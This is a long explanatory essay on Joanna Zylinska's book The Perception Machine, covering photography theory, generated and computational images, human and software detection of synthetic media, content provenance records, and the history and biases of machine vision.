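# Joanna Zylinska's "The Perception Machine" (2023): photography, machine vision and generative AI

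## The book and its central idea

*The Perception Machine: Our Photographic Future between the Eye and AI* is a work of media philosophy by Joanna Zylinska, a theorist and artist at King's College London. The MIT Press published it in November 2023. It is about photography at a time when cameras depend on software, other software produces convincing pictures without a camera, and machines process many images that no person ever sees.

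Zylinska starts from a disagreement. In 2021 Andrew Dewdney, who studies networked images at London South Bank University, published a book called *Forget Photography*, while the media theorist Lev Manovich declared that photography was "young again". Zylinska thinks photography has a future, but a strange one. She considers the future of the machine-made images people still call photographs together with the future of the people who make these images and are shaped by them. She calls the period "after-photography", meaning a time that photography has formed.

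Joanna Zylinska is Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice at King's College London and interim director of its Centre for Attention Studies, according to the university's page *Joanna Zylinska*. She moved there in 2021 from Goldsmiths, University of London, where she had co-headed the media department, according to the announcement *King's appoints new Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice* (2021). She has written nine books and also makes and curates art. *The Perception Machine* has a series of her collages in place of a written preface, and later chapters discuss her films and drone pictures.

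Zylinska laid the groundwork in her 2017 book *Nonhuman Photography*. Most photography theorists had assumed that a person takes a picture for other people to look at. Zylinska objected that this leaves out surveillance cameras, satellites, drones and endoscopes, whose images often have no human maker or viewer in the usual sense. She saw a nonhuman side in family albums too, because birthday and holiday pictures follow technical settings and social habits at least as much as anyone's free choice. In *The Perception Machine*, she keeps that claim but turns back to the human, asking what happens to people who live among such images.

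### Four kinds of image

The pictures discussed in the book differ in where their pixels come from. In a digital photograph, a sensor behind a lens measures light, and software turns the measurements into a grid of coloured dots. On a phone, the software often merges several exposures into one picture, a practice called computational photography. For computer-generated imagery (CGI), someone describes the shapes, surfaces and lamps in a virtual scene, and a program calculates what a camera placed there would record, so no physical light is needed.

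A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One produces images, the other learns to distinguish them from real examples, and the first improves until its images pass as real. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a written prompt. Both GANs and diffusion models produce generated images, meaning that a trained model makes the picture and no camera records the scene. What a model can produce depends on its training data, the images and captions it learned from.

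Zylinska generated the book's own example images in June 2022. She typed the book's title into DALL·E 2, a diffusion model from OpenAI, and on the second attempt got a grid of pictures that recalled a 1924 poster by the Soviet artist Aleksandr Rodchenko, which shows a staring eye, cameras and the words "Kino-Eye". The lettering in the grid was nonsense and changed from one variation to the next. She remarks that the model seems to have handled the inscription as a picture and not as text. She made a second image on the NightCafe website with VQGAN+CLIP, an older method in which one network generates a picture, another scores how well it fits the words, and the program keeps adjusting the picture to raise the score.

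Image generators in 2026 routinely produce pictures with legible, correctly spelled text. They also edit uploaded photographs from written instructions and can keep a face or object recognisable from one image to the next. The garbled lettering therefore reflects the technology of its time, as does some of Zylinska's enthusiasm. She credits GANs and DALL·E with some of the "boldest and most surreal" images of the day, and part of that surrealism came from systems that could not yet do what their users asked.

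### Flusser: the camera and its program

Zylinska takes much of her theory's vocabulary from Vilém Flusser (1920–1991), a Czech-born philosopher who did his main work on photography in the early 1980s, so little in the theory depends on the software of 2022. Flusser sorted images by how they are made. People make traditional images, such as cave paintings and oil paintings, by hand, while an apparatus produces technical images, which include photographs, films, television and video. He described technical images as mosaics of particles, and thought they work less as depictions than as models for how people should experience the world and behave in it. The media historian Mark Poster found the division too rigid, because it treats old pictures as magic and overlooks the technique in them. Zylinska agrees but keeps the category of technical images because it draws attention to the machinery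 behind an image.

Flusser defines an apparatus as a device or institution whose program sets in advance what its users can do with it. His main example is the camera, whose program contains every picture its design allows. A photographer who presses the button produces one of them. The camera serves the photographic industry, which serves the industrial complex, which serves the wider social and economic order. Flusser asks who writes the program at each of these levels.

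This is why he calls users "functionaries". A functionary in an office carries out a procedure that somebody else designed, and may do it very well. Someone who uses the portrait mode on a phone is in much the same position, because she picks the moment and the subject, but engineers have already decided how a good portrait should look.

Flusser leaves some room for freedom, but only inside the apparatus. People can't do much about the laws of physics, but they can bend the programs of cameras and institutions, because other people wrote them. He called those who try "envisioners", people who "turn an automatic apparatus against its own condition of being automatic". Zylinska gives a small example from her teaching. In 2020 a master's student, Ben Prideaux, fed Google's image recognition service pictures of things that look like faces, among them an electricity socket, a drawer handle and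 a banana. The software missed the faces that people see at once in these pictures.

It is unclear how much such a trick achieves. Prideaux granted that engineers could train a better system to find the faces, and Flusser had already warned that apparatuses absorb attempts at liberation and use them to enrich their programs. In *Retreat from Nihilism*, Morris-Reich calls the freedom that Flusser offers narrow, partial and essentially negative, because it exists only as a response to a much stronger order. That reading seems right, and it means that anyone who borrows the theory, including Zylinska, has to explain why a given act of resistance does more than help engineers improve their products.

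### Virilio's case against automated sight

The other half of the title comes from Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French theorist of war, speed and technology, whose *The Vision Machine* appeared in French in 1988 and in English in 1994. His vision machine joins a camera to a computer so that it can interpret what it records. *Vision Machine* (Armitage, 2026) explains that these images often go to another machine for analysis without a person ever seeing them. Virilio gives the everyday example of an automatic door. In *The Accident of Art, III* (2006), a blog's extract from his conversations with the critic Sylvère Lotringer, he says that something unprecedented happens when "the door sees me" and interprets his passing by.

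The door shows why the loss is political. Someone stopped by a guard at a gate can argue with him, and a court can later ask him what he saw. If a system does the interpreting, on terms its owner chose, there may be nobody to ask. Virilio traced the habit of deferring to such systems to the battlefield. McAllister's *Virilio* (2008) sets out Virilio's history of the "logistics of perception", his term for the organisation of sight around control and destruction. In this account, millions of soldiers in the two world wars learned to trust the gunsight and the aerial photograph over their own eyes, and the habit then spread through society. Virilio followed it into propaganda, marketing and courtrooms that rely on video. *Temporal Imaging, Reality TV, and The Vision Machine*, an essay on the artist Ben Grosser's website, identifies two further harms in Virilio's account. Machines that interpret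 people at home erode the line between private and public space, and in a war fought through images, what looks plausible matters more than what is true.

Virilio also claimed that people who leave looking to devices lose the ability to look, then to remember, and finally to imagine, because picturing what comes next draws on memory. His evidence for this is thin. He cited studies of weakening central vision, teachers' reports of pupils who cannot picture what they read, and an old observation that the young in France began to wear glasses once lamps came into fashion. McAllister objects that he treats the body as passive. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who greatly influenced him, regarded canes and spectacles as extensions of the senses, whereas Virilio thought that optical devices replace them. She also suspects him of mourning a lost ideal of the human, in prose that offers no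 way out, although she notes his remark that he wanted to wrestle with technology as Jacob wrestled with the angel, to transfigure it rather than destroy it. His political argument still holds despite these objections, because it depends on machines making judgements that people cannot inspect or contest, not on people's eyesight getting worse.

Zylinska writes that a political critique of automated perception is "very much needed", but she rejects the history in which natural human sight comes first and machines then take it over. Drawing on the philosophers Bernard Stiegler and Gilles Deleuze, she argues that vision and perception "have always been machinic", though not always mechanical or computational. In her account, people have always seen with the help of tools, trained habits and other pictures they have in mind, and human beings and their techniques have developed together. If so,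 there is no untouched way of seeing to mourn or restore, and it is more useful to redesign how people and their tools see together.

Zylinska's title changes Virilio's "vision" to "perception". "Vision" suggests an eye, which a camera might replace. She defines perception as the way in which sensory information "is selected, processed, and interpreted", which includes touch, hearing and movement and gives the perceiver an active role. She wants people to be able to act within the machine, whereas in Virilio's account they are mostly subjected to it.

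Her reply answers the nostalgia, but it is less effective against the example of the door. Spectacles change what the wearer sees but leave the wearer to judge it, whereas an automatic system takes over the judgement as well. The long history of lenses and habits has no bearing on who should control that judgement. Zylinska needs Flusser's question about who writes the program to address this, which is perhaps the best reason for combining the two thinkers. Her publisher describes the book as a remix of them in the MIT Press Podcast's episode on *The Perception Machine* (2023).

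### The layers of the perception machine

The perception machine is the combined system of bodies, imaging devices and social institutions that makes and reads images. Zylinska takes the broad sense of "machine" from Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari, who applied the word to social arrangements as well as technical ones, and she says hers is more like a system than a single object. Its several layers are easiest to follow through an example. Suppose a woman takes a selfie outside a café and posts it from her phone.

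The lowest layer is the biological perceptual system of humans and other animals. As the woman squints at the light, tilts her head and checks her face on the screen, her eyes, brain and hand are already selecting what will count as the picture. The next layer is the camera. Zylinska describes image-making as a temporary halt in a flow of light, and the phone does this by merging a few exposures, finding the face and perhaps smoothing the skin.

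Then the picture enters a network of devices. The platform's software compresses it, tags it, copies it to data centres and selects whose screens will show it. Zylinska stresses that, besides carrying meaning, an image at this point can trigger a command or be matched with another image, whether or not anyone looks at it. The selfie may also become training data for an image generator, which then reuses pieces of it in other people's pictures.

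For the fourth layer, the social and political order, Zylinska draws on Flusser's apparatus and on the historian Michel Foucault's *dispositif*, an arrangement of institutions and rules that governs conduct. The platform sells attention, so it rewards some poses over others, and the woman has learned which ones. The café may have chosen its wall tiles to photograph well; Zylinska notes that people now design restaurants and even whole cities to look good on Instagram. She also cites Tijion Esho, a cosmetic doctor who coined "Snapchat dysmorphia" to describe patients who want surgery to match their retouched pictures. In such cases the social order affects the first layer, the body. The fourth layer also includes governments, and Zylinska quotes Ariel Goldberg and Yazan Khalili, who chair the photography department at Bard College, on the state as "the ultimate camera".

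In its broadest sense, the perception machine is the world as modern people know it through images. Most people who have heard of that café know the street outside it only from a few hundred selfies.

The concept of the perception machine is wide, but it does rule out some explanations. If perception was a mixed system from the start, Virilio's claim that pure sight came first and mechanical sight followed cannot be true. An account of the selfie also cannot stop at the woman's vanity or at the phone. But the concept gives no way to tell its own parts from one another. If the platform shows the selfie to almost nobody, the cause might be a smudged lens, the ranking code, a commercial decision or bored followers. All four belong to the perception machine, and the concept doesn't help identify which is responsible. Flusser's chain is cruder but has a direction, since each level serves the next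 and one can follow it upward to look for whoever set the rules.

Zylinska would probably not count this as a fault. She says at the outset that her "conceptual tangle" is deliberate, because she is writing from inside the thing she describes. A more serious difficulty is that she uses "perception machine" for two different things. In the introduction the machine already exists, and she sets out to challenge its "antihumanism". By the fourth chapter she is trying to build one, by which she means a conceptual framework for seeing the world better. Readers have to check nearly every time whether the phrase refers to the problem or to her proposed response.

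## Whether generated images are photographs, and what still counts as evidence

For most of photography's history, calling a picture a photograph meant, among other things, that light from a real scene had made it. Theorists call this physical link the index and usually compare it to a footprint, which only a foot could have left. A generated image can look like a photograph without having this link. Zylinska calls something photography if it "remembers and resembles" photography and looks and feels like photography to a human observer, so a convincing portrait from DALL·E qualifies.

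Her reasons are partly practical. People with phones still say they are taking photos, and the camera and software industries have kept the word too, although calculation has replaced much of what light and chemistry used to do. She also takes from the theorist Yanai Toister the idea that photographs form a family, with overlapping features but no single feature common to them all. Finally, she admits to a preference, writing "I want photography to go on," even if what goes on no longer works like photography.

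The family idea gives her less support than she needs. Relatives share ancestry as well as looks, so Toister's point allows origin to count too. Her own examples also fit her definition poorly. In her second chapter, she says that the perceiver need not be human and lists QR codes among the things that function as photography, although they don't look like photographs.

### The dispute over the word

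Andrew Dewdney wants to drop the word "photography". In *Forget Photography* he argues that it prevents people from understanding what has happened to images now that they circulate on networks. Someone who calls a picture in a social media feed a photograph tends to think of a photographer and a moment, and to overlook the platform that ranked the picture and makes money from it. Dewdney prefers the term "network image". He also argues that photography helped to build colonial and capitalist power and was never "an innocent bystander" to the events it showed.

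Zylinska accepts most of this, including the history. She objects that theorists have announced the end of many eras without persuading the people who take pictures, and that the same reasoning would require everyone to forget the camera, the computer and the printed book. She also thinks Dewdney overlooks the pleasure people get from making and sending photographs. That pleasure is real but has little bearing on whether the word misleads.

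Zylinska has a better argument for keeping the word "photography." Image generators learned from billions of photographs, and she told Pacovsky in *In Conversation* that photography is a ghost in those datasets and that she keeps the word to bring it to light. Dewdney thinks the word hides the infrastructure behind images, but for image generators, at least, it points to the people who took the pictures, a part of that infrastructure that "AI image" leaves out.

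Fred Ritchin and Joan Fontcuberta are concerned more with photography's lost role as evidence than with the word "photograph". In *After Photography* (2009), Ritchin, who writes on photojournalism, argued that photographs were losing their authority because viewers often could not tell who had made them or how they had been altered. Fontcuberta, a Catalan artist and theorist, went further in a 2011 manifesto for the newspaper *La Vanguardia*. He wrote that photography's historical mandate to guard truth and memory had ended, and he called what was left "post-photography". Their case has grown stronger since, because a forger in 2009 still needed skill and, usually, a real picture to start from, and generative AI has removed both requirements.

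Zylinska answers partly with a different term, "after-photography". It describes a time that photography has shaped, whereas "post-photography" describes a kind of picture and how people make it. She wants to think about that time without mourning. But it is unclear what a philosophy of after-photography would add. Labad (2024), in *On How to Hack the Perception Machine (After Photography)*, admires the book's case studies but says that it does not deliver the philosophy it promises. The chapter that introduces this philosophy supports her criticism. Zylinska says there that it concerns the photographic event more than the photographic object, but she leaves the event's timing, frequency and scale for later investigation. A reader who wants to know whether to believe a given picture gets little more than the definition based on how images look.

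In 2022, the artist Eryk Salvaggio argued for judging images by their origin. He called generated images infographics, "data patterns inscribed into pictures". On this view, a generated image of a kiss is a kind of chart of how kisses look in the training data. In *Diffused Seeing*, her follow-up to the book, Zylinska (2024) replies that theorists had already described photography itself as an engine of visualisation. She adds that people have doubted what a photograph is since the medium began, and mentions spirit photography, in which the dead seemed to appear beside the living.

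Zylinska's history is right, but it supports Salvaggio's view as much as her own. Spirit photographs fooled grieving families because the families believed a photograph was a trace of something that had been in the room. In the same article, Zylinska remarks that people often struggle to distinguish a photographic image from a synthetic one that looks like a photograph, though under her own definition there would be no distinction to make.

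### A phone picture, step by step

Her best evidence against defining photographs strictly by their origin is the phone most people carry. She told Pacovsky that a phone always captures a sequence of images, and that nobody can take an unprocessed photograph any more.

Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in August 2025, is a good example, and its early processing steps are common to most modern phones. The camera starts recording frames when the app opens. When the user presses the button, the software picks several frames and chooses a sharp one as its reference. To correct for shaking hands, it divides the other frames into small tiles, shifts each tile to match the reference, and then averages the frames. Averaging reduces the random speckle, called noise, because the noise differs from frame to frame while the scene stays much the same. With *n* frames the noise falls by a factor of about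 √*n*, so nine frames leave about a third of it. Where something moved, such as a passing cyclist, the tiles do not match and the software relies on fewer of them. Further processing removes the remaining noise, which can blur away the texture of grass, then sharpens edges and brightens shadows.

Up to this point, nearly every part of the picture still depends on the scene. If the cyclist had worn a red jacket instead of a blue one, the picture would have shown a red jacket. This dependence is a reasonable test of whether the scene caused the picture, and a picture merged from a burst of shots passes it.

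At the highest zoom settings, by contrast, a diffusion model on the phone fills in missing detail. The phone's longest lens magnifies five times, so at 100× the software works from a crop one-twentieth the width and height of the frame. On a 48-megapixel sensor, that leaves about 120,000 pixels, roughly 400 by 300. The broad shapes still come from the scene, but the texture of a roof or the strokes of the letters on a distant sign may come from the training data. Zylinska quotes the artist Adam Harvey as saying that light in computational photography has become "the weights and biases of an archive's afterglow". He means that what a model learned from old pictures shapes the new one.

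Samsung's "Space Zoom" pictures of the moon show how this affects evidence. Herrie's *On Deepfakes and Dog Whistles* uses them, among other examples, to question the sharp division between real and fake. In 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon, displayed it on a monitor and photographed the monitor with a Samsung phone. The phone added craters that weren't in the blurred picture. They looked like the moon's craters, so the result was fairly accurate as a picture of the moon, but it was worthless as evidence of what was in front of the lens. For the same reason, the phone would have missed a new crater on the real moon.

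The two definitions agree about everyday pictures and separate elsewhere:

| Picture | By causal origin | By resemblance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone picture merged from a burst | Photograph | Photograph |
| Distant sign at 100×, with generated detail | Photograph in outline, not in fine detail | Photograph |
| Camera picture in which a model has replaced one object | Photograph, except in the replaced area | Photograph |
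| Portrait generated from a text prompt | Not a photograph | Photograph |
| Photogram, made by laying objects on light-sensitive paper | Photograph | Often not |

Defining photographs by their origin is more useful than Zylinska suggests. The definition cannot always give one answer for a whole picture, but an editor or a judge seldom needs one. They need to know whether the part that matters, such as a number plate, depends on what was in front of the camera. Resemblance, by contrast, helps explain why a generated picture of a burning building can frighten people just as a real one does.

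### What Zylinska says about truth

Zylinska writes that photography's role as "incontrovertible evidence of fact" now lies largely in the past, but she rejects the claim that photographs have stopped being evidence. Against Fontcuberta, she points out that people who grew up with digital images still treat the photograph as a witness. They know that pictures are constructed, yet they say "pics or it didn't happen", and they often treat the same picture as both manipulated and truthful. In the interview with Pacovsky, she adds that passports still carry photographs.

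These statements are consistent as long as the emphasis is on "incontrovertible". A photograph can support a claim without settling it, much as a witness can, and courts have commonly asked somebody to confirm that a picture fairly shows the scene. But Zylinska is describing what people believe, and whether they are right depends a good deal on how well they can judge the pictures they see.

### How well people tell the difference

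In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed an online quiz they had built at Microsoft. Players saw 15 pictures, one at a time, drawn from about 350 real and 700 generated ones. Over one week in August 2024, some 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did best on portraits and worst on landscapes.

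Players misjudged real photographs as well as generated images. Based on the published totals, they called roughly four in ten of the real photographs fake. The three pictures that players misjudged most often were all real. About 87% of players took one of them for AI. It shows American troops in Afghanistan with a helicopter whose rotor blades look still because of a fast shutter speed.

Other studies report very different scores. Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI* (2025) describes research in which people judged about five in six images correctly. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users scored only 54%, but Pavão had deliberately chosen difficult pictures. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026 on real faces and on portraits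 from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants averaged 85.2%. Among those using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or 18 points between the ages of 30 and 60.

The choice of pictures probably explains much of the spread. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the participants in the phone group who did better said they had looked for odd textures or a painting-like appearance. Roca and colleagues suspect that the public has learned the over-refined, studio-quality style of the popular generators. If so, people are recognising a style, and they will misjudge real photographs that share it and generated images that look like snapshots. This is awkward for anyone who wants to combine Zylinska's definition with her respect for photographs as evidence, because people judge by appearance, and appearance is unreliable.

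*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic evidence in court, cites research in which users considerably overestimated their ability to spot generated content.

Generated video is harder to detect. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven video generators from 2025 and 2026 to make 2,420 clips, each showing a single person speaking in public, and mixed them with 271 real ones. All the clips were silent and five seconds long. Viewers caught 52.6% of the generated clips and recognised 76.0% of the real ones. Shykula and colleagues call the first figure near chance, which is a little harsh, because viewers said "fake" more than twice as often to generated clips as to real ones. Still, they missed nearly half the fakes and rejected about a quarter of the genuine clips. The same viewers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections.

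Software did no better when Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect sorting scores 100, one detector fell from 94.3 on another test set to 49.8 on the new clips, and the best of the nine reached 69.7. The Microsoft team reported over 95% for its own detector on its quiz pictures. Both results can be true because detectors often fail on generators they weren't trained on, but only Shykula's result describes what a newsroom faces when a new generator appears.

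### False denials and missing labels

Doubt about pictures also gives people a reason to dismiss real ones. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can benefit from this. They showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of political scandals, some as text and some as video, and varied how the politician responded. Falsely claiming that the story was misinformation raised support for the politician when the report was text, but did little when it was video. This is the best evidence that footage kept its authority, and it favours Zylinska over Fontcuberta. But the experiments predate the wide use of convincing video generators, and viewers in *DF26* rejected a quarter of real clips, which suggests that the same denial might work better now.

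Labels would help, but many political advertisers don't use them. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterm elections. More than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to *Fortune*'s report *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). Some of the ads used AI in place of stock footage, which doesn't mislead viewers about anything important. Others were deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never gave. The count includes only videos that researchers recognised as AI-made, so the true share without a label may be higher.

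### Signed records

Roca and colleagues conclude that viewers need content credentials, which are signed records of how a file was made, along with watermarks. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a camera that follows the standard takes a picture, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data. It stores the hash with information about the device and the processing, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate. An editing program can add its own signed entry, and the record can include the use of a generative model. Pixel 10 phones attach such a record to pictures taken with their camera app.

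The case for a record of an image's origin is strong because the record does not depend on anyone judging the picture by eye. It lets a stranger check, at least in part, whether an image is a photograph under the definition by causal origin. The record is no use for a definition by resemblance, because adding or removing it doesn't change how the picture looks.

Signed provenance records have well-known weaknesses. A screenshot drops the record, and so do many websites when they compress a file. A camera can validly sign a picture of a staged scene, or of a monitor showing a generated image. Keys and software can also fail. In 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not taken. A missing record doesn't show that a picture is fake, since most genuine pictures have none.

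Provenance records move trust from the picture to its record, and from there to the companies that make the devices and issue the certificates. Flusser's question about who writes the program applies to those companies. Newspapers and courts have long relied on negatives, named photographers and witnesses, so this is a smaller break with the past than it sounds. The records keep some photographs usable as evidence by making part of this checking quicker. They help least when a bystander films a police shooting on an old phone, because her video has no signature and an editor who wants to use it still has to find her and ask what she saw.

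## Whether machines can see, and whether fairer data is enough

Many images never reach a human viewer. At a passport gate, a program compares the traveller's face with the photograph stored in the passport, then opens the gate or keeps it shut. The filmmaker Harun Farocki called images used in such tasks "operational images". Machine vision is the engineering of systems that extract information from images to perform these tasks. Zylinska doubts that these systems see, and she thinks that correcting their training data would leave much of what is wrong with them unfixed.

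### From a cat's brain to the computer

The engineers' case starts with an experiment on cats. In 1959 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex, a part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. They lightly anaesthetised the cats, used a drug to stop their eyes from moving, and showed them dots and other shapes of light. The dots had little effect. Then some cells began firing rapidly, and Hubel and Wiesel worked out that the cells were responding to the edge of the slide, where light met dark. A given cell fired most for an edge or slit of light at a particular angle.

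A computer can find edges too. If the brightness of five neighbouring pixels is 10, 10, 10, 200 and 200, subtracting each from the next gives 0, 0, 190 and 0, and the large number marks the edge. The neuroscientist David Marr developed a general theory of vision that starts with steps like this. In *Vision* (1982) he defined sight as "discovering from images what is present in the world, and where it is". In his theory, seeing a mug on a table involves three stages. The first picks out edges such as the rim. The second estimates how far away each visible surface is and how it slants. The third describes the mug as a cylinder with a handle, which holds from any angle.

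Engineers seldom write such stages by hand now. They train neural networks on examples, and the early layers often come to respond to edges anyway. This suggests that Hubel and Wiesel found something useful for sight in general. It also supports the engineers' view that a system that reliably identifies what is in front of it, and where, does most of what people need sight for.

Zylinska objects that the theory grew out of a laboratory experiment on animals that could not move and were looking at shapes that meant nothing to them. She calls it a myth of computer vision that researchers can extract the essence of sight this way. Her criticism doesn't undermine the finding about edges, since scientists often keep most conditions constant to study one. But the finding doesn't show that seeing consists only of such steps.

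### Seeing by moving

The psychologist James Gibson based his account of vision on animals that move. As a woman walks towards a doorway, its frame spreads outwards in her view, while the point she is heading for stays put. Gibson called this pattern optic flow. She can use it to perceive both the layout of the room and her own movement, and it stops when she stands still. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he therefore treated seeing as something people do with their whole bodies.

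Zylinska also cites a 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain". They recorded signals from the frog's optic nerve and found fibres that responded to small, dark, moving objects, such as a fly. They concluded that the eye speaks to the brain in "a language already highly organized and interpreted". This counts against the idea that the brain receives a neutral picture and then interprets it. It is less of a problem for Marr's approach, because the processing may begin in the eye.

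In 1990 the biologist Gerald Edelman and his colleague George Reeke asked whether anyone could build a perception machine, and proposed Darwin III, a simulated creature with a movable eye and a jointed arm. As it looked and reached, some of its simulated nerve connections grew stronger and others weaker, and it gradually sorted the objects it encountered into categories without being given a list of them. Edelman and Reeke compared this to natural selection among the nerve cells of a single animal. The designers still chose the values that guided the selection, such as a preference for light at the centre of the eye.

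Gibson and Edelman disagree on a point that Zylinska passes over. Gibson thought that the information an animal needs is already in the light and the animal picks it up. Edelman and Reeke denied that information exists in the world in this way, and held that each creature makes the categories it needs. If Gibson is right, a robot with a camera and legs could pick up much of the information a person does, but if Edelman and Reeke are right, it would also require something like needs of its own. Zylinska leans towards the second view.

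Zylinska objects that Darwin III has no culture. Edelman and Reeke thought cultural transmission irrelevant to how perceptual systems evolve. In reply, she cites the anthropologist Tim Ingold, who argues that skills such as walking and playing an instrument are never purely natural or purely cultural. On a British street, Darwin III might learn to group red pillar-shaped things together, but it would never learn that people post letters in them. This is a fair criticism of what it could perceive, although its makers were asking the more basic question of how categories arise at all. The objection doesn't fit today's large image models well, because they learn plenty of culture from pictures and captions that people made, though they usually have no body.

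Zylinska illustrates active seeing with *Flowcuts*, a series of images she completed in March 2020. She played two video games set after a catastrophe, *The Last of Us* and *Everybody's Gone to the Rapture*. She was bad at the first and kept getting killed. She lingered at the edges of the game world instead of pursuing the mission, took screenshots, and then layered several views of the same scene. Each finished picture keeps traces of several positions. She calls the practice "screencutting" because the player cuts a still image out of a continuous flow.

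The pictures show clearly that what one sees depends on how one moves. Zylinska is less convincing when she also recommends screencutting as training in perception. The player sits at a screen moving her thumbs, and the flow comes from a virtual camera with one viewpoint, which is close to the model of sight that Zylinska wants to leave behind. She grants that a city walk might do as well and offers no evidence that players see better afterwards.

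### Trivial and nontrivial machines

Zylinska wants her perception machine to be "nontrivial", a word she takes from Heinz von Foerster. He was an Austrian physicist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In a 1971 lecture, he called a machine trivial if the same input always produces the same output. In a nontrivial machine, earlier steps affect later responses.

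A machine with two inputs, A and B, is enough to show the difference. In state 1, A gives 0 and B gives 1. In state 2, A gives 1 and B gives 0. Each B input also switches the machine to its other state. The trivial machine in the last column always behaves as if it were in state 1.

| Step | Input | State of the nontrivial machine | Nontrivial output | Trivial output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
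| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1, then switches to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 2, then switches to 1 | 0 | 1 |

Nothing in the nontrivial machine is random, but someone who sees only its inputs and outputs would find that A gives 0 at one moment and 1 at another. With many more inputs and states, working out the rule from outside soon becomes impractical. Von Foerster worried mainly about people. He thought schools turn nontrivial children into trivial ones, and that a perfect test score shows a student has become "completely predictable".

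Neither von Foerster nor Zylinska uses this distinction to sort present-day AI systems, but it can be applied to them. A classifier whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed is trivial, because the pictures it has already labeled don't affect how it labels the next one. The same network is nontrivial during training, when each batch of pictures changes the weights. An assistant that stores earlier conversations is nontrivial even if its weights never change, because a photograph from last week can affect its answer today. But if the stored conversations count as input rather than as part of the machine, the assistant is trivial.

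Knowing that a machine is nontrivial also doesn't help much in judging whether it is good for people. A shop's camera system that remembers every visitor is nontrivial, while a camera that checks bottles for cracks is trivial and harmless. Zylinska partly acknowledges this when she writes of the unjust operations of a "nontrivial vision machine". Memory makes a system harder to predict, which is a drawback when the system makes decisions about people.

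### Learning without labels

Following Edelman and Reeke, Zylinska also argues that AI vision takes its categories as given, a claim that is easier to test. It was true of most image recognition in the 2010s, when people labelled photographs "dog" or "bicycle" and trained networks to produce the same labels.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision model that Meta trained without labels. At each step, the training program cuts two large and eight small crops from a photograph. It trains one network, the student, to produce numerical descriptions of the crops that match those of a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. It also trains the student to fill in descriptions of hidden patches. A crop of a dog's ear and a crop of the whole dog should therefore end up with similar descriptions, even though no label identifies either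 as a dog.

When the finished model processes an aerial photograph, its descriptions separate roads, houses and greenery. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), the first DINO model's attention maps, which show the parts of a picture the network uses most, already looked remarkably like outlines of objects.

Taken literally, Zylinska's claim is out of date. But people still influenced what DINOv3 learned, because they chose the pictures. The Meta team began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. Software grouped similar images and sampled the groups evenly, which left 1.689 billion. The team added images that resembled those in existing research collections. One training batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet-1k, a collection researchers had built around a list of a thousand categories.

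This selection helped much more on one test than on another. In a shorter trial run, a model trained on the raw Instagram pool identified plant and animal species with 70.1% accuracy, while one trained on the chosen mixture reached 87.0%. On a test of everyday objects, the mixture raised accuracy only from 70.3% to 72.8%. Even the raw pool reflected Instagram users' choices about what was worth photographing, which fits Zylinska's broader view that perception is always partly cultural.

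Models of this kind can also guide movement. In *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025), robots using DINOv3 for vision matched or outperformed robots using an older network trained on labelled pictures, across a range of object-handling tasks. DINOv3 had learned from still images, so a machine apparently doesn't have to move about to learn to see usefully. But Edelman and Reeke also wanted categories that matter to the perceiver, and a robot has nothing to lose if it drops a cup.

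Machines now see by Marr's definition, and a robot that steers by what its camera picks up sees at least in part by Gibson's. Zylinska also raises the question of experience, citing the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem of consciousness". Nobody has explained how brain activity produces the experience of seeing, so there is no agreed way to check whether a machine has it.

In *Machine Vision*, Jill Walker Rettberg largely avoids the question and asks what people and machines see together, using her family's robot vacuum cleaner as one case. Michelsen (2024), in *Who Sees with Machines*, welcomes the hope in this approach but objects that Rettberg's "we" hides differences in power. Rettberg's family could choose to have a vacuum cleaner with a camera, but a driver cannot choose whether a street camera reads her number plate.

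### The crop and the pixel

In September 2020, Twitter users complained that when a picture showed a white person and a Black person, the cropped preview tended to show the white person. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that it had tested the cropping tool for bias before launch, but admitted that it should have published how it did so. Zylinska uses the episode as an example of a racial blind spot in computer vision.

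Twitter's researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra then ran a larger test, reported in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). The software predicted where people would look and cropped each picture around the single point with the highest score. The researchers placed photographs of celebrities side by side, using 10,000 random pairs for each comparison, and recorded which face contained that point. When a white woman was paired with a Black man, it fell on the woman's face 63.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal treatment. Twitter's *sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* reported overall differences from parity of 8 percentage points in favour of women over men and 4 in favour of white over Black people.

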